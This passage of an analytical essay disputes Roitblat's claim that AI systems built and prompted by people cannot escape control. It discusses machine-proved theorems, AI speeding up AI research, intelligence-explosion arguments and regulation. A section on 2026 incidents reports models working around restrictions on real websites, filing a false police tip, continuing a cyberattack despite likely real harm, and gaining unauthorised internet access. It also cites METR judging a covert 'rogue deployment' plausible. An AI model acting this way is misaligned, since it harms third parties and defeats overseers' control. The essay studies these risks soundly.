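Roitblat could reply that proving a theorem in Lean is a path problem, and he never denied that machines could solve those. A Lean proof starts from given assumptions and reaches a given statement by permitted steps, and a program checks whether the solver has succeeded. This matches his definition of a path problem almost word for word.

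But Roitblat's favourite example of insight, the colouring argument for the checkerboard, is itself a proof that no covering exists, and it can be written in Lean. Either the checkerboard was never an insight problem, because a formal goal and permitted steps make any problem a path problem, or the Unique Games Conjecture could be an insight problem too, even if it is provable in Lean.

The defence also overstates how far the steps are "given". A proof may introduce any definition, so the possible moves include inventing a new code or a new sort of certificate. Trying definitions at random would take practically for ever. Finding a useful one fits Simon's account of insight as guided search better than Roitblat's view that a machine cannot change its approach by itself.

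Some of the results do look more like skilled reuse. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a whole strip where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues suggest that its originality may be slight, because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Another result is an algorithm that multiplies large whole numbers in fewer than the *n* log *n* steps that experts had believed optimal. David Harvey writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that it builds directly on a 2021 method by him and Joris van der Hoeven.

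Finding new uses for an existing representation can be inventive too. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. He found this trick in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative.

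### Who posed the problems

People chose all of the roughly 4,000 problems, so the autumn's results do not undermine the part of Roitblat's argument that concerns formulating problems. An open problem in mathematics already reflects years of human work, because somebody had to notice the question, find the right terms for it, and persuade others that it mattered. Roitblat's example is *E* = *mc*². He writes that anyone who has passed school algebra can solve the equation, but Einstein had to think of mass and energy in a new way to formulate it.

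Mathematicians made similar points in October. Nicholas Williams, also writing in Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that mathematicians "have to think about what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Harvey thinks the model is far better than any human at the part of research that consists of solving hard problems. PSI's staff likewise set their system to work on related open problems after its success, and along the way it improved its own theorem twice.

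The systems did pose some problems for themselves. Nobody told OpenAI's model to look for a strange recursive code, or PSI's to work on determinants. These were intermediate problems on the way to a goal that people had set, which is what Simon meant by a problem that is well structured in the small. A general intelligence in Roitblat's sense would also have to decide what is worth proving. Proving other people's conjectures, however difficult, gives little evidence about whether a system can do that. It also doesn't test ill-structured problems such as climate policy, where no proof checker like Lean can verify a solution.

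### What a correct answer can show

Roitblat's most general argument would apply even if a machine solved every problem it was given. Passing a test does not show that a system is generally intelligent, even if any generally intelligent system would pass it. Concluding otherwise is the logical mistake called affirming the consequent. Roitblat writes that one cannot tell who took the cookies from finding the cookie jar empty. Similarly, an exam candidate with full marks may have known the subject or only the answer key.

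Roitblat supports his argument with a thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. The machine would converse well without any intelligence. Roitblat proposes a similar trick for the first version of the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. People could generate all the suitable patterns and label each with its rule, and the model would only have to report the labels.

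Both examples are logically sound, but they work only if somebody can build the list. A grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible fillings. Roitblat supposes that a manageable number would remain because the puzzles are restricted to simple concepts, but he does not show this.

Almost all evidence in science would be a fallacy if it had to work as deduction. A success still counts as evidence when it would be unlikely without the supposed cause. Let *G* be the hypothesis that a system has a general ability, *N* that it uses some narrower method, and *S* its success. Then

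P(*G* | *S*) / P(*N* | *S*) = [P(*S* | *G*) / P(*S* | *N*)] × [P(*G*) / P(*N*)]

If *N* is memorisation and the test is an old one with published answers, success is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and success favours neither. Roitblat is right about many benchmarks for this reason. An unsolved conjecture has no published answer to memorise, so P(*S* | *N*) is practically zero and memorisation is not a plausible explanation for success.

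Other narrow methods could still explain the result. The day after OpenAI's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, suggested one in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026). He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might just make clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a program can check every answer. The proofs alone do not show which is true, but they do show that the machine can solve such problems, which Roitblat had predicted it could not do. His argument about tests concerns how a machine succeeds, so it does not support his prediction that the machine would fail.

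The argument would also make Roitblat's position impossible to refute if it were applied to every success, since any success could have had some narrower cause. He does not go quite that far, and asks for experiments that test whether an ability is general. He compares them with work from the 1980s on whether animals had learned specific associations or were using concepts. Such experiments change the task so that the two explanations predict different results.

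ARC-AGI-3 partly achieves this. Its games have no stated goal, so a stock of rules for transforming grids would be of little use. Comparing GPT-6.2's scores with the adapted and standard set-ups also comes close to an experiment on anthropogenic debt, because the difference depends on what people added. By this comparison, the adaptation accounts for about the last 30 points, and the model keeps most of its performance without it. Roitblat could still object that the games resemble others in the training data, but researchers could test that objection by building games that don't.

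An experiment on Roitblat's full definition would have to withhold more from the system than the goal of a game. Researchers could give a system the literature of some field, but no question, and have it look for problems. Specialists who didn't know the source of the problems would then judge whether they were worth working on.

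## Whether dependence on people keeps AI under control

Because AI systems depend on people, Roitblat expects better machines to change the jobs people do but not to end human existence. The eleventh chapter of his book is titled "The coming robopocalypse?", and in the article adapted from the book he writes, "There will be no robo-apocalypse." In the catalogue abstract, he calls fears of a "singularity", an explosive and uncontrollable growth of machine intelligence, "completely unfounded".

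In his 2025 paper, Roitblat lists what people contribute to a language model and concludes that models this dependent "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent". He says he does not mean to debate future risks directly, but he thinks current models are too basic to pose the risks that worry governments.

He does expect another kind of harm, and he thinks the foreseeable risk comes from stupid machines and credulous people who trust them to do what they cannot. Face recognition is his example of AI that people want to regulate because it is too stupid. Such software can do harm without having aims of its own. In January of 2020, the year the book came out, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed because they believed software that had matched his driving-licence photograph to a shop's security video.

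### What people supply

Roitblat compares a language model to a marathon runner who drives to within a few feet of the finish and then walks across. The drive represents the model's anthropogenic debt. He writes that to become autonomous, a model would have to overcome this debt and create its own representations and evaluations.

Of the 17 human contributions Roitblat lists, seven concern the network's design: the number and types of layers, their connections, the activation functions, the number of attention heads, the context size, and how words are turned into numbers. Seven more concern training: the data, the training task, the regimen for each layer, the optimization method, the measures of progress, human feedback, and the rules for using that feedback. Only three are made when someone uses the finished model: the choice of problem, the prompt, and settings such as "temperature",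 which controls how random the output is.

By late 2026, AI systems partly supplied many of the things that AI had depended on people for. Laboratories use models to write practice problems and worked solutions for other models. Since 2022, Anthropic has trained models partly on the judgements of another model, which compares answers with principles that people wrote. In mathematics, a proof checker can mark the answers. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. When one AI agent divides a job among several others, it also writes their prompts.

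AI models can also do more work from a single human prompt than they used to. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report on models' "time horizons" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. It was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

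AI has taken over less of the work of choosing problems and measuring progress. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task close to what Roitblat lists as "training progress measures and criteria". METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This roughly matches Roitblat's distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems.

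Roitblat could object that a model which writes training data learned to write from people, so the models trained on that data still depend on people indirectly. But people also get their language and most of their concepts from other people, and nobody concludes that they cannot act for themselves. How much a model has inherited from people is therefore weak evidence about its autonomy. Models' dependence on new human contributions, however, has shrunk since 2025, mostly in work that a program can check.

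### How much AI research AI does

AI's dependence on people would shrink faster if AI took over the research that produces new models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how far this had gone. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which does not mean that AI did 80% of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the added 0.9, and the pace without it would be about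 1.2.

These figures depend heavily on the method used. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the work AI did. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Still, if METR is even roughly right, a list that credits the machine with only gradient descent is out of date.

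### Being built by people and obeying them

Roitblat infers that because a system needs people to build it, it cannot act against their wishes once built, but this does not follow. His marathon comparison is about credit. The runner who drove most of the way deserves no medal but still reaches the finish line. Control depends on whether people can notice unwanted behaviour and stop it, and 14 of the 17 human contributions are complete before the model does anything.

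Those 14 do not let designers foresee everything the model will do, either. People choose the data and the training task, but gradient descent sets the parameters, and nobody can reliably predict from billions of parameters how a model will behave in a new situation. People have more control through the choice of problem and the prompt. A model that needs a new instruction at every step stops when the instructions stop. People lose some of this control as models do more work on each prompt.

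A much older program shows how little the origin of software affects whether people can control it. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. A person had written every line of it, so its anthropogenic debt was total, yet it spread much more aggressively than Morris had intended and made thousands of computers too slow to use.

Morris's program could do little except copy itself, so it also shows that a program can be dangerous without being general. Roitblat does not claim that every system short of general intelligence is safe, because he expects harm from stupid machines. He could argue that a self-copying program is a nuisance, whereas ending human existence would take general intelligence. That may be true, but it would rule out only the worst outcome. A system could do a great deal of damage without the full range of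 human abilities, especially if it were very good at writing software.

### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed failures of control in the autumn of 2026. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

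In OpenAI's case, a research model gained limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

These events contradict the phrase "cannot escape control" if it is taken literally. People had built the models, given them their tasks and set the restrictions, and the models still did things that people had tried to prevent. Choosing the problem did not prevent this, because it left the method to the models.

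Some of the details support Roitblat's argument. Anthropic also assessed a group of cybersecurity incidents from July, in which it had told the models to carry out attacks as an exercise. It judged their actions "misaligned" but found that they had never strayed from the exercises, coordinated with other agents or hidden evidence. In some cases they had tried to stop. A false tip that police marked as spam also looks more like stupidity than superior intelligence. But a simple misunderstanding does not explain everything, because when Anthropic edited the record of one incident to include stronger signs that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 continued the attack even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

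METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of the year. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it judged it plausible that the companies' own agents could have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep operating by themselves without anyone knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR and Roitblat therefore agree about the level of risk from those models, but METR judged only particular models on a particular date, while Roitblat's "cannot" covers every model that depends on people to the same degree.

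### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a singularity owes much to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

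Roitblat quotes Good's definition without discussing Good's argument, but his view implies an answer to it. He considers general intelligence an ill-structured problem that will take insights nobody has had yet. His example of a past insight is backpropagation, the method of correcting errors that made it practical to train neural networks with several layers. If every major advance needs an insight of this kind, and machines cannot have insights, then no machine will start Good's sequence.

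The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make it hard to argue that machines cannot have insights. A machine skilled at AI research would also be enough for Good's feedback, even if it didn't surpass people at everything. METR's estimate suggests that a weak form of this feedback is already happening, with people still taking part.

How far it can go depends on the work that stays with people. Suppose people do a fraction *h* of the work at their old speed, and machines do the rest *m* times faster. If the two parts have to follow one another, research as a whole speeds up by

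*S* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*m*)

*S* stays below 1/*h* however large *m* becomes. If people must do a fifth of the work, for example, research can never go more than five times faster. Choosing research directions may well be work that people must do, and Roitblat's argument is strongest here. But the limit on *S* rises whenever machines take over more of the human part.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, perhaps less than a year away. That extrapolation starts from tasks with clear answers, but it would also have to hold for research judgement, where METR's tests found the models weak.

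In 2017, three years before Roitblat's book appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered a similar argument by Francois Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI puzzles. Chollet had argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilization, with its books, tools and accumulated knowledge, so no single machine could design a better one by itself. Yudkowsky's response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

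Yudkowsky replied that this argument depends on a general rule that no single agent can get much further on a problem than human civilization has, and that the game of Go refutes this rule. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned only by playing against itself, took three days to surpass all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations. Yudkowsky also pointed out that civilization had no outside teacher, so a system can in principle improve without one. And showing that a machine needs some experience or help does not show that it needs enough to slow it down much.

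Roitblat's response about Go is that its rules specify every state and move perfectly, so computers can play one another without human intervention. Yudkowsky anticipated that someone might draw a sharp line between Go and general problem solving, and asked why anyone should believe it exists. Roitblat would answer that a game, unlike research, comes with a representation. His case against an intelligence explosion therefore depends on his argument that machines cannot find representations for themselves.

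### Regulation

Roitblat wants policy to rest on a realistic view of what computers can do and what they might become. In 2025 he added that rules based on misunderstanding would be "either ineffective or harmful". He mentions California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Roitblat suggests that researchers begin by analysing the anthropogenic debt, because a clear account of what people contribute would affect regulation, investment and fear of AI.

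That is a good proposal even for someone who rejects his conclusion about control, since it would show regulators where people still control these systems and where they no longer do. But his own view of progress is a reason to want a shutdown capability early. Roitblat thinks progress towards general intelligence may appear to stall until somebody makes a crucial discovery, after which only a small step may remain. That could leave little time to build safeguards. Since its pause, OpenAI has had a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
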